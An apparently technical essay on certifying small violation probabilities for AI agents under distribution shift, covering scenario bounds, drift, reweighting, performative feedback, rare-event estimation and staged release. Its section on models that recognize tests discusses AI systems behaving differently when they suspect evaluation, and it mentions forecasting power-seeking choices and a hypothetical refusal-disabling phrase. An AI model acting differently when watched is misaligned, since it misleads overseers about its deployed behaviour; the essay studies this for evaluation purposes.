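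Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use this distance to extend the scenario approach. They start with the adversarial risk, which is the chance that a fresh case from P has some altered version, within a distance R, that breaks the rule. To bound it, they count the sampled cases that meet at least one of three conditions:

- some version of the case within distance R breaks the rule;
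- a version that the designer included in the optimization sits exactly at the rule's limit;
- a version that the designer included in the optimization breaks the rule.

This count is the adversarial complexity. It replaces the ordinary complexity in the formula for the risk interval, whose upper end, ε̄, bounds the adversarial risk with confidence 1 − β. The count covers every version of each case within R, even if the designer optimizes against only a few altered copies or none.

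If the Wasserstein distance between P and Q is at most μ, the same design satisfies

V_Q ≤ ε̄ + μ/R

The added term takes three steps to derive:

1. Pair the cases from P and Q so that the average distance within a pair is at most μ. By Markov's inequality, at most a share μ/R of the pairs can be more than R apart, since otherwise the average would exceed μ.
2. Take a deployed case that breaks the rule. If its partner is more than R away, it belongs to that share, so this happens with probability at most μ/R.
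3. If its partner is within R, then the partner is a case from P with a rule-breaking version within reach. The probability of this is at most the adversarial risk, and so at most ε̄.

The designer can choose R. A larger R shrinks μ/R but raises the adversarial complexity, so Campi and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the best bound. Trying h values lowers the confidence from 1 − β to 1 − hβ. The bound also holds if someone picks Q after seeing the finished design, as long as Q stays within μ of P.

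### How tight the Wasserstein bound is

To test the bound, they drew points at random from a disc of radius 1 and took the smallest convex shape that contained them all. A new point counted as a violation if it fell outside the shape. They then constructed two harmful shifts. One moved the points nearest the disc's edge onto the edge, and the other moved points from just inside the shape to just outside it.

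| | 500 points, μ = 0.001 | 2,000 points, μ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on V_Q | 20.9% | 6.6% |
| Measured, points moved to the disc's edge | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| Measured, points moved just outside the shape | 11.8% | 3.7% |

The bound was about 1.8 times the worse of the two results in both experiments, which is close for a guarantee that must cover every possible shift of that size. But in the first experiment, points moved by an average of only a thousandth of the disc's radius, and nearly 12% of them ended up outside the disc. An optimizer pushes a design up against the data, so a small shift in the wrong place causes many violations.

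They also used flight data from NASA, which flew a small remotely piloted aircraft into stalls to study loss of control. They used 1,350 data points from 12 flights to fit a band that predicts the aircraft's lift from its angle to the air, then tested the band on four other flights. A violation is a measurement outside the band. The robust design also had to contain 15 copies of each data point, altered to represent differences between flights.

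| | Ordinary design | Robust design |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the band | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| Upper bound without perturbations | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Measured on the same 12 flights | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Upper bound with perturbations | 12.0% | 2.9% |
| Measured on the other four flights | 1.9% | 0.3% |

Making the band 18% wider cut the bound with perturbations to a quarter. But the shift was too small to show whether the extra protection was needed, since the ordinary design's error on the new flights was still below its bound without perturbations. The bound with perturbations also covers the worst version of each case, which nobody can observe in real data. Campi and colleagues multiplied the measured rate by four as a rough substitute, and said this was only the best they could manage. The design had 12 independent draws to support a claim about a new flight, because such a claim depends on the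 number of flights sampled, as with environments in reinforcement learning.

### When the added term swallows the guarantee

In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) applied the bound to a simulated system that moves in two dimensions for 25 steps. They used 1,000 sampled trajectories to estimate the region that the system will occupy at each step. A new trajectory counts as a violation if it falls outside the estimated region at any step. They then slightly moved the average starting position and the average disturbance, widened the spread of both by about 5%, and drew 3,000 trajectories from the shifted system. They put the Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted distributions at no more than μ = 0.0243. In five repetitions with three shapes of region, the measured violation rate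 was always below the bound.

How much this shows depends on R, but the text doesn't give its value for this test. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, they perturbed each trajectory by up to 0.03 in each coordinate. If they used 0.03 again, the added term is 0.0243/0.03, or 81%. Almost any design satisfies a bound above 81%, so measured rates below it are weak evidence that the theory is useful.

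R would have to be 2.43 to reduce the added term to 1%. The starting positions in the earlier experiment all lay in a box 1.2 wide, so the regions would need a margin twice as wide as the box. An added term of 10% would need a margin a fifth as wide as the box, which might be practical, but few people would accept a 10% tolerance for anything dangerous. Pantazis and Chong acknowledge that the term can grow large for bigger shifts unless the designer changes R.

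The method suits problems where distance has a physical meaning. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) models a car-park manager who sells storage in the batteries of parked electric cars. The manager doesn't know when drivers will leave or how far the batteries may charge, but both quantities have natural units. Changes to customer messages have no such unit. Suppose the shop counts the words changed and believes that messages have moved by 0.1 words on average. An added term of 1% then requires R = 10. But changing ten words is enough to turn a question about a delivery into a request for somebody else's address, so nearly every recorded message would have a version within ten words that makes the agent leak. The adversarial complexity would approach the number of cases, and ε̄ would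 approach 100%.

### Shifts that build up over time

When conditions drift, older data becomes less relevant. *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment* (Shukla, Zhang and Xie, 2024) lets each scenario come from its own distribution and protects the design against perturbations of size r around every scenario. The shift adds a term ρ/r, where ρ limits the Wasserstein distance between the distributions at any two times. The bound ρ can also depend on the two times, so older scenarios can count as further away. The designer has to know ρ, including how far away the next distribution will be, before anyone has seen data from that distribution.

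A shop that only tests a frozen agent can apply the same idea with total variation to account for drift. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 conversations a day without a violation, and the distribution moves by at most 0.01% a day in total variation. The zero-failure formula still bounds the average violation probability over the test period, even though the days differ. To bound tomorrow's violation probability, the shop adds the average total variation distance between the tested days and tomorrow.

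| Days of data | Bound from the clean record (β = 10⁻⁶) | Added for drift | Bound for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.20% | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| 17 | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.17% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 0.52% |

Beyond about 17 days, collecting more data makes the bound worse. This shop can never certify 0.1% this way, because by the time it has enough conversations, the early ones no longer represent its current customers. It would need more conversations per day or evidence that the drift is slower.

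### Reweighting the old data

If the shop knows which cases have become more common, it can count them more heavily. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) weights each old case by its estimated density ratio, which is its probability density in the new data divided by that in the old. The shop can estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it trains on equal numbers of each and the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the ratio is p/(1 − p). This requires new inputs but no new outcomes, so the shop could use December's messages before anyone has checked December's replies.

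The method needs an assumption about what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the outcome for a given input doesn't. For the shop, the chance of a leak in reply to a given message would have to be the same in December as in March. This assumption would fail if the account database had changed in the meantime. Under label shift, the mix of outcomes changes, but each outcome still comes with the same kinds of input.

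In one experiment, a model had to give a range that contains an unknown cost in 80% of cases, a tolerance of 20%. The experiment shifted the average of every input feature by one standard deviation and measured how often the cost fell outside the range.

| Input features | No correction | Ratio from a kernel method | Ratio from a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 25% | 22% |
| 4 | 45% | 16% | 19% |
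| 8 | 58% | 25% | 17% |

With eight features, the uncorrected range failed almost three times as often as it should have, and the classifier fixed the problem. The kernel method was less reliable, and with two features it did slightly worse than no correction.

Cai and colleagues prove that the coverage differs from its target by at most

(largest weight / smallest weight)/(n + 1) + TV(Q, Q̂)

where n is the number of cases used for calibration and Q̂ is the distribution that the estimated weights imply. Total variation has come back, but it now measures the error in the estimate instead of the whole shift. The first term can also be large. With weights between 0.1 and 10 and 1,000 calibration cases, it is about 10%. Like conformal risk control, the guarantee holds on average over samples and inputs.

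Reweighting can't supply evidence that the old data lacks. If 100 of the shop's 10,000 test conversations were about shared accounts, and they now make up 10% of all conversations, those 100 carry a tenth of the weight in the new estimate. If a kind of message never appeared in the test, there are no old cases to reweight. Text is also usually represented by hundreds or thousands of numbers, far more than the eight features, and nobody can check directly whether a ratio estimated in so many dimensions is right.

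### Sampling whole distributions

Another option for a company that sells the same agent to many shops is to treat each shop's distribution as a random draw from a distribution over distributions, called a meta-distribution. The company samples some shops, tests the agent at each, and uses the results to make a claim about the next shop. It can also learn from the sampled shops which distributions are plausible, and design for the worst of them.

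This assumes that the next shop comes from the same population as the sampled ones, but it doesn't require knowing the distance between P and Q. The strength of the guarantee depends on the number of shops sampled. If the agent meets its tolerance at all of 20 randomly chosen shops, and those 20 results are not in doubt, the chance that it misses its tolerance at the next shop could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 shops, all of which must meet the tolerance. The assumption fails if a shop signs up because it has unusual customers, or if something unprecedented happens next year.

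### Shifts that the system causes

The system's design can also shift the distribution. If the shop's filter blocks every reply that contains a long number, customers who want their order number will ask for it in other ways, and next month's messages will differ from the ones used to tune the filter.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, write P_x for the distribution that results from deploying the design x. They look for a design x* that has the lowest cost c(y) among all designs y for which

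P_{x*}(g(y, δ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

In other words, x* is the best design for the data that x* itself produces. It is a fixed point, so if the shop deploys x*, collects new messages and tunes the filter again, it gets x* back. A different filter might be better overall, provoking less of a reaction and blocking fewer harmless replies, but the shop would never find it by retuning, because it takes the current messages as given each time.

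To find the fixed point, Zhu and Han repeatedly deploy a design, draw scenarios from the distribution it causes, and solve the scenario program to get the next design. Whether this process settles depends on K, which is how far the next design moves when the current one moves by one unit. Suppose the filter has a single strictness setting from 0 to 10. If a filter at strictness x leads the shop to choose 2 + 0.5x next, then K is 0.5, and a shop that starts at 0 moves to 2, 3, 3.5 and so on towards 4. If it leads the shop to choose 12 − 2x, the fixed point is still 4 but K is 2, and a shop that starts at 5 moves to 2, then 8, then −4, which is off the scale.

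The loop is certain to converge if K is below 1 (the contraction condition), because each round then multiplies the remaining error by at most K. K rises with how strongly the design affects the distribution and with how steeply the constraint changes as the design moves. It falls when the cost function has a sharper minimum and when some design satisfies the constraint with room to spare. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes up to 10 rounds if K is 0.5 and up to 135 if K is 0.95, so a team that retunes weekly could need more than two and a half years in the second case.

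The scenario guarantee in each round covers the distribution that the previous design caused. If moving the design by one unit changes the probability of any violation by at most L, then

violation probability after deployment ≤ ε + L × (distance the design moved)

At the fixed point, the design stops changing and the extra term vanishes. Until then, each retuned filter is deployed with a certificate that holds for the previous filter's users.

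Zhu and Han also prove that the loop converges when it uses samples, provided the sample size grows slowly from round to round. Their proof assumes that the scenario solution approaches the best design at tolerance ε as the sample grows. That assumption is usually false for a program that enforces every sampled constraint. A larger sample contains more rare cases, so the solution moves towards the worst-case design, which can be far from the best design at a tolerance of 1%. The loop might still converge, but to a more cautious design than the theorem describes. Holding the sample size fixed, or discarding a fixed fraction of the scenarios, would avoid this.

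### What a simulated filter can show

Zhu and Han illustrate the loop with a simulated filter for a language model. The filter is linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the numbers representing a text. Simulated users responded to each update by changing their inputs, with a formula determining how much, and the filter then learned from the changed inputs. Over repeated rounds, the filter and the inputs stabilized.

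This shows that the loop can settle when users respond in a smooth, limited way. It doesn't show that real users respond that way, because Zhu and Han wrote the response rule themselves. Oddly, the printed rule makes every simulated user's input easier for the filter to classify. If the rule's sign were reversed, the shop would face a harder problem, and the result might not carry over.

Deployed filters are usually neural networks, whose constraints aren't convex in their parameters, so the uniqueness and convergence proofs don't cover them. Real users also learn from one another, react with a delay, and sometimes stop using the product. The simulation suggests that a developer who retunes a filter on data from its own users should check whether the changes get smaller each round. If they don't, K may be above 1. Drawing conclusions about a particular deployed model requires measuring how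 its users respond.

### Models that recognize tests

A model can also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The model may be frozen, as the zero-failure formula requires, but the cases differ. Test conversations may contain cues that real ones mostly lack, such as made-up names, unusually neat problems or tools that don't quite work. These cues are part of the case δ, so a model that recognizes a test is responding to a shift between P and Q.

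If some feature of the conversation always distinguished tests from real use, the total variation distance would be 100% and the elementary bound would give no guarantee. The Wasserstein distance might still be small, since a feature such as an odd name changes the conversation only slightly. But the model's behaviour could change completely in response, in which case the adversarial complexity would be high.

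The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose the shop's agent does the same in 96% of test conversations and never in real ones, and that conversations where it suspects nothing are otherwise alike in both. Those conversations make up 4% of testing but all of real use, so they are 25 times as likely in real use. By the density-ratio bound, a certified limit of 1% becomes 25%. Counting directly gives a similar answer, because only 55 of the 1,375 clean test conversations would be free of suspicion, and 55 clean trials support a tolerance of 22%. To support 1%, the shop would need 34,375 test conversations.

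That calculation is a worst case, and we can't conclude from the 96% figure that it applies. A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that believes it may behave as usual. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If the rate were also 96% in real conversations, the model's suspicion would create no shift. The figure could also understate the shift, because a model may recognize a test without showing any sign of it.

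### What to measure in deployment

A developer could start measuring the shift by training a classifier to tell test conversations from real ones. Suppose that, on fresh data, it labels 30% of real conversations and 10% of test conversations as real. These are the probabilities of the same event under Q and P, so the total variation distance is at least 20%, apart from sampling error. The bound on V_Q needs an upper limit on the distance, but this method gives only a lower one, because a classifier that detects no difference may have missed one that matters.

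The developer can avoid the problem by measuring V_Q directly. If people check 1,375 conversations chosen at random from a period of real use and find no disclosure, the agent met a 1% tolerance during that period with β = 10⁻⁶, whatever the distance from P. However, staff have to read customers' conversations, and any leaks have already happened. The shop could first let the agent draft replies to live messages while employees decide what to send. This tests the agent on real messages before it can do harm, but misses any change in what customers write once the agent is answering them. The shop would also have to repeat the check, because each sample describes only the period it came from.

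To measure the effect of test recognition, the developer can replay real conversations inside the test environment and compare the violation rate with the rate in service. Because the customers' messages are the same, a difference beyond chance would point to something about the test environment. Detecting a rise from 1% in the test to 2% in use would take about 2,300 conversations in each setting. The developer could also record how often the model considers that it might be in a test in both settings, since the 96% figure covers only one of them.

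To measure shifts that the system causes, the shop can randomly assign customers to two versions of the filter and compare the two groups' messages a month later. Both groups experience the same season and news, so a lasting difference between them must come from the filters. Dividing that difference by the distance between the two filter settings gives an estimate of L for the quantity compared. To predict the effect of the next retuning, the shop needs L for disclosures, which it can estimate by running one frozen agent and filter on both groups' messages and comparing the resulting disclosures.

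## Whether very small violation probabilities can be demonstrated

Even when test cases match real use exactly, a developer may be unable to run enough of them. For example, a model used a billion times a year may need a violation probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per use to stay within a limit on yearly harm. The zero-failure test requires about 30 million trials without a violation to support that figure at 95% confidence.

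### What the trials cost

The table gives the number of trials without a violation needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the violation probability is below ε, which is about 3/ε by the rule of three. It also estimates the money or working time those trials would take for three kinds of test. The estimates use invented figures of one cent for a short reply that another model judges, $10 for a long agent task, and five minutes for a person to read one case, with a working year of 1,800 hours.

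| Tolerance ε | Clean trials | Short automated tests | Long tasks | Human reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | $3 | $3,000 | 25 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | $30 | $30,000 | 250 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | $300 | $300,000 | 1.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | $3,000 | $3 million | 14 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | $30,000 | $30 million | 140 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | $300,000 | $300 million | 1,400 years |
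| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | $3 million | $3 billion | 14,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | $30 million | $30 billion | 140,000 years |

A large developer could afford short automated tests for every probability in the table, but it would struggle to find three billion independent prompts that resemble real use. For long tasks, few developers would test for probabilities below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. If a person has to judge every case, even 10⁻⁴ takes more than a year of one person's work. The shop can't buy real conversations, and at 1,000 a day it would need 82 years to collect 30 million.

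If an automated judge's miss rate is known, people need to read only the replies it flags. A judge that wrongly flags one clean reply in 10,000 would produce 3,000 false flags in 30 million replies, which would take people about 250 hours to review.

The system also has to be much safer than the tolerance to have a good chance of passing. If its true violation probability is half the tolerance of 10⁻⁷, it will commit at least one violation, and so fail, in 78% of tests of this length. At a tenth of the tolerance, it will fail 26% of the time. A tester who decides beforehand to allow one violation needs about 47 million trials instead of 30 million.

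### The classic arguments about software

Safety engineers faced this problem when aircraft began to depend on software. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could establish the reliability such software needs. By the zero-failure formula, showing that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour requires three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000.

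Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways to avoid this testing. One is a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolates it. They found that using these models still requires excessive testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails in one hour out of 10,000, and they fail independently, two or more fail together in about three hours out of 100 million. But someone has to show that the failures are independent, and measuring joint failures that rare takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of several AI safeguards faces the same difficulty.

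Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead us to expect. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so after t clean hours each value of λ gets that weight. Averaging the chance of surviving another x hours over these weights gives

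∫ e^(−λ(t+x)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + x)

A system that has run for a given time without failing has even odds of running for the same time again without failing. After a year without failure, for example, it has even odds of getting through the next year, and it would need a billion hours without failure to have even odds of surviving another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they wrote the paper in response to requirements of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some safety-critical systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Aviation regulators rely largely on how a manufacturer develops and checks its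 software.

The arguments apply only partly to AI. An hour of flight takes an hour to test, unless a simulator can run faster, but a developer can give a language model millions of short prompts in a day. Testing to 10⁻⁷ is therefore feasible for short prompts, but not for an agent that works for hours on each task, because each test takes too long, as with aircraft.

### What driverless cars' mileage shows

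*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made the same calculation for cars. Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. More demanding comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't provide sufficient evidence before the cars went on sale.

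Ten years later, one company has driven that far. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and its count reached 271.3 million by the end of June. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, the fleet passed 275 million in July and had reached about 350 million by early December. Waymo accumulated these miles while carrying passengers, so the evidence arrived after the system's release.

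The 275 million figure also assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't show whether the fleet meets the standard for deaths alone.

For more common harms, the evidence is strong. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,026, a difference far too large to be due to chance. An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

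These averages can still hide a dangerous situation. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to declare an "imminent hazard". Freeway construction zones make up a small part of the 350 million miles, so a high failure rate there barely changes the average. The relevant exposure unit is one drive through a construction zone. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the record doesn't cover rural ones.

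Waymo describes its mileage as a retrospective check and bases its readiness decisions on a safety case. A critic of Kalra and Paddock made a related point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, arguing that nobody builds a driverless car without taking many precautions, so the miles add to confidence that people already have. But the resulting confidence depends heavily on how much they could justify beforehand.

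The amount of testing needed depends heavily on prior confidence. Suppose a system either never breaks the rule or breaks it slightly more than once in ten million uses. Someone who starts out 90% sure that it never does needs about 7.5 million trials without a violation to become 95% sure. Someone who starts at 50% needs 29.4 million, almost as many as the zero-failure test requires. Prior confidence reduces the testing needed only for people who already have good reason to trust the system.

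### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues try to learn more from each test than whether the reply was harmful, which is all an ordinary test records. They estimate the probability that a prompt produces the harmful reply, even if that probability is one in a million. They then use the riskiest prompts in a small sample to predict how risky the worst prompts will be in a large one.

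They call this number p the elicitation probability. For a specific sentence, such as a one-line recipe for chlorine gas, the model's own word probabilities give p directly, without any sampling. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Convert each p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the tiny values.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the sample. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that in many cases the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b. Fit that line.
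3. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, where n is the number of prompts in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the single riskiest has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in prompts. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest of those 100,000 is therefore 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%. Testing one reply to each of the original 1,000 prompts would probably have found no violations.

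To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results for up to 90,000 prompts. For the chance of at least one harmful reply, they compared the forecasts with results for a simulated 500,000 prompts. They also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, to see how many would make the model choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The alternative in the table fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

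| Quantity forecast | Average error, in powers of ten | As a factor | Bell curve's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 6 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned action | 1.05 | 11 | 4.10 |

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value, which is a good result for events that the sample didn't contain. Still, the forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time. A regulator couldn't treat such a forecast as an upper limit without adding a margin, and the method doesn't yet supply one. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work.

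In place of the missing samples, the method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data. This assumption fails if the worst prompts are dangerous for a different reason than the less harmful ones. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that switches off the model's refusals. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the ten highest scores would not reveal the phrase's effect. The method also assumes that deployment prompts come from the tested distribution, although attackers adapt their prompts to the model.

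The longest extrapolations covered about three powers of ten because Jones and colleagues had to be able to check the results. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six, and nobody knows whether the line on their graph stays straight that far, though they argue that billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation on it.

### Making rare outputs common

Another way to save samples is to make the model misbehave more often and then correct the estimate for the increase. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains this method, called importance sampling, for text. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt once in a million tries, and an altered copy does so once in ten. If every harmful reply is 100,000 times more likely from the copy, the tester counts each one as 1/100,000 of a reply. A thousand tries with the copy produce about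 100 harmful replies, which count as 0.001 of a reply in total. Dividing by 1,000 tries gives 10⁻⁶, the original model's rate. A thousand tries with the original model would almost certainly produce no harmful replies.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 1,000 samples of this kind mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. This agreement is weaker evidence about very rare replies, because 10,000 ordinary samples will usually contain no example of a reply much rarer than one in 10,000 and can't confirm an estimate of one in a million.

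The hard part is building the altered copy. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes an ideal guide for this, a score that is updated after every word and gives the probability that the text will end in the harmful event. But before the first word, that score is the probability the tester is trying to estimate. Training a model to predict the score is no easier, because an event with probability μ occurs only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs. Testers therefore use a rougher guide that doesn't have to rank every text correctly.

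*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) surveys the field and describes it as still at an early stage. One method, by Angell and colleagues, builds the altered distribution in rounds, each of which raises the probability of texts similar to the samples that came closest to the rare event. Weighted ensemble sampling does not change the model. The tester generates many texts in parallel, copies those that are getting closer to the event, and divides each one's statistical weight among its copies. If a tenth of the texts pass each of nine successive stages, the tester can estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ with thousands of runs instead of billions.

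These methods use fewer samples but rely on the assumption that the altered copy, or the score that decides which texts to copy, leads to every important kind of failure. If the altered model almost never leaks data as computer code but the original sometimes does, the estimate will usually be too low. The samples may not reveal this, so the estimate can be badly wrong even when its margin of error is narrow.

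Most of these methods also fix the prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does average over prompts, and it covers probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the range that matters here. It uses a setting introduced by Wu and Hilton, in which the model always picks the most likely next word fragment and the event is that it picks a particular one. Some estimators in this setting search for inputs that produce the fragment. Others sample activations, the internal numbers the model computes from an input, and estimate how often these would make the model pick the fragment. This second approach works only if the sampled activations resemble those that real inputs produce. Picking a single word fragment is also very different from an agent's decision, many steps into a task, to disclose somebody's address.

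Jones and colleagues suggest combining importance sampling, to measure each prompt's risk, with extrapolation, to account for the prompts nobody sampled. Forecasts would then also cover harmful behaviour that takes many forms, but they would depend on the assumptions behind both methods.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also collect the missing samples from real use, a few at a time. Utah is doing this with a system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams and gels. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

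If the reviews found no errors in 100 patients, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3% at 95% confidence, and with 500 patients it would be 0.6%. But Utah doesn't require error-free reviews. To leave the first stage, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians across hundreds of cases and miss no "hard stops", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That document also describes the reviews somewhat differently, with two physicians approving each early prescription and later audits covering at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

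| Patients | Upper limit with no disagreements | Upper limit at exactly 95% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6.9% |

Two competent doctors may prefer different creams, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagree with 4%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 patients is under 2%, so a rule requiring perfect agreement would stop almost any system.

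The hard stops matter more. They block patients for whom the treatment might be unsafe, including anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne, so only those patients test them. If 20 of the 500 should have been stopped and the system stopped all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of such patients.

Utah has changed another pilot for a similar reason. Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions, could originally move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 for each group of medications. If ten groups had shared the original 250 equally, a clean record would have supported an upper limit of 1.2% overall but only 11% for any one group. In a third pilot, for psychiatric medications, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. If Legion only just passed, it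 could claim only that its disagreement rates were no higher than about 3.6% in the first stage and 1.6% in the second.

Staged release limits how many people a bad system can reach. By the rule of three, if one stage has no violations, a next stage k times as large should produce at most about 3k violations on average. Going from 100 patients to 500 therefore risks about 15 violations. The same is true of every later fivefold increase, and eight fivefold increases would take a pilot from 100 cases past the 30 million needed to demonstrate a violation probability of 10⁻⁷.

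Getting that evidence may justify fifteen unsuitable acne creams, especially as a severe reaction returns the system to full human review, but it would not justify fifteen successful attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Staged release can therefore demonstrate a very small violation probability only where the first few violations are tolerable. Utah's office accepts this limit and is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer does more harm or is harder to undo.

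### Checking forecasts against deployment counts

Companies that serve billions of requests could test whether the forecasting methods work. A developer would use about 100,000 prompts from recent use to forecast the frequency of perhaps 60 kinds of minor violation, such as revealing a confidential system prompt. It would publish the forecasts before a release, each with a 95% upper limit, then count the violations in the next billion requests.

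At a true rate of 10⁻⁷, a billion requests contain about 100 violations. If the developer could find them all, that would be enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. An automated judge that wrongly flags one request in 100,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms for people to read. Reading a random sample of the unflagged requests would almost never turn up a missed violation, so the developer would have to plant known violations to learn how many the judge misses.

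If the forecasts were independent and the true rate stayed below the limit in all of the first 59, the developer could be 95% confident that the limits hold at least 95% of the time for violations of this kind. Several failures would show that the tail changes shape somewhere beyond the sampled data, and the developer could look at which behaviours caused them. Harms that call for a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ would remain untested, because nobody can let them happen often enough to measure their rate.

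## Who should set the tolerance, and against what comparison

Whether a violation probability is acceptable depends on what it is compared with, even when it has been measured perfectly. Suppose the shop knows that its agent discloses another customer's data in 0.1% of conversations. If the human staff it replaced did so in 0.2%, the agent is an improvement per conversation. But if it handles ten times as many conversations, it makes five times as many disclosures.

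Anyone who calls a risk acceptable has decided whether to count the total risk or only the risk the system adds, whether to compare it with human performance or a fixed number, and whether to judge one system alone or all systems together.

### Ten developers under one limit

Suppose a regulator allows each developer of advanced AI at most a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If ten developers operate exactly at the limit and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, even though every developer complies.

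| | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One developer at 1% a year | 1% | 9.6% |
| Ten developers at 1% a year each | 9.6% | 63% |
| Ten developers at 0.1% a year each | 1.0% | 9.5% |

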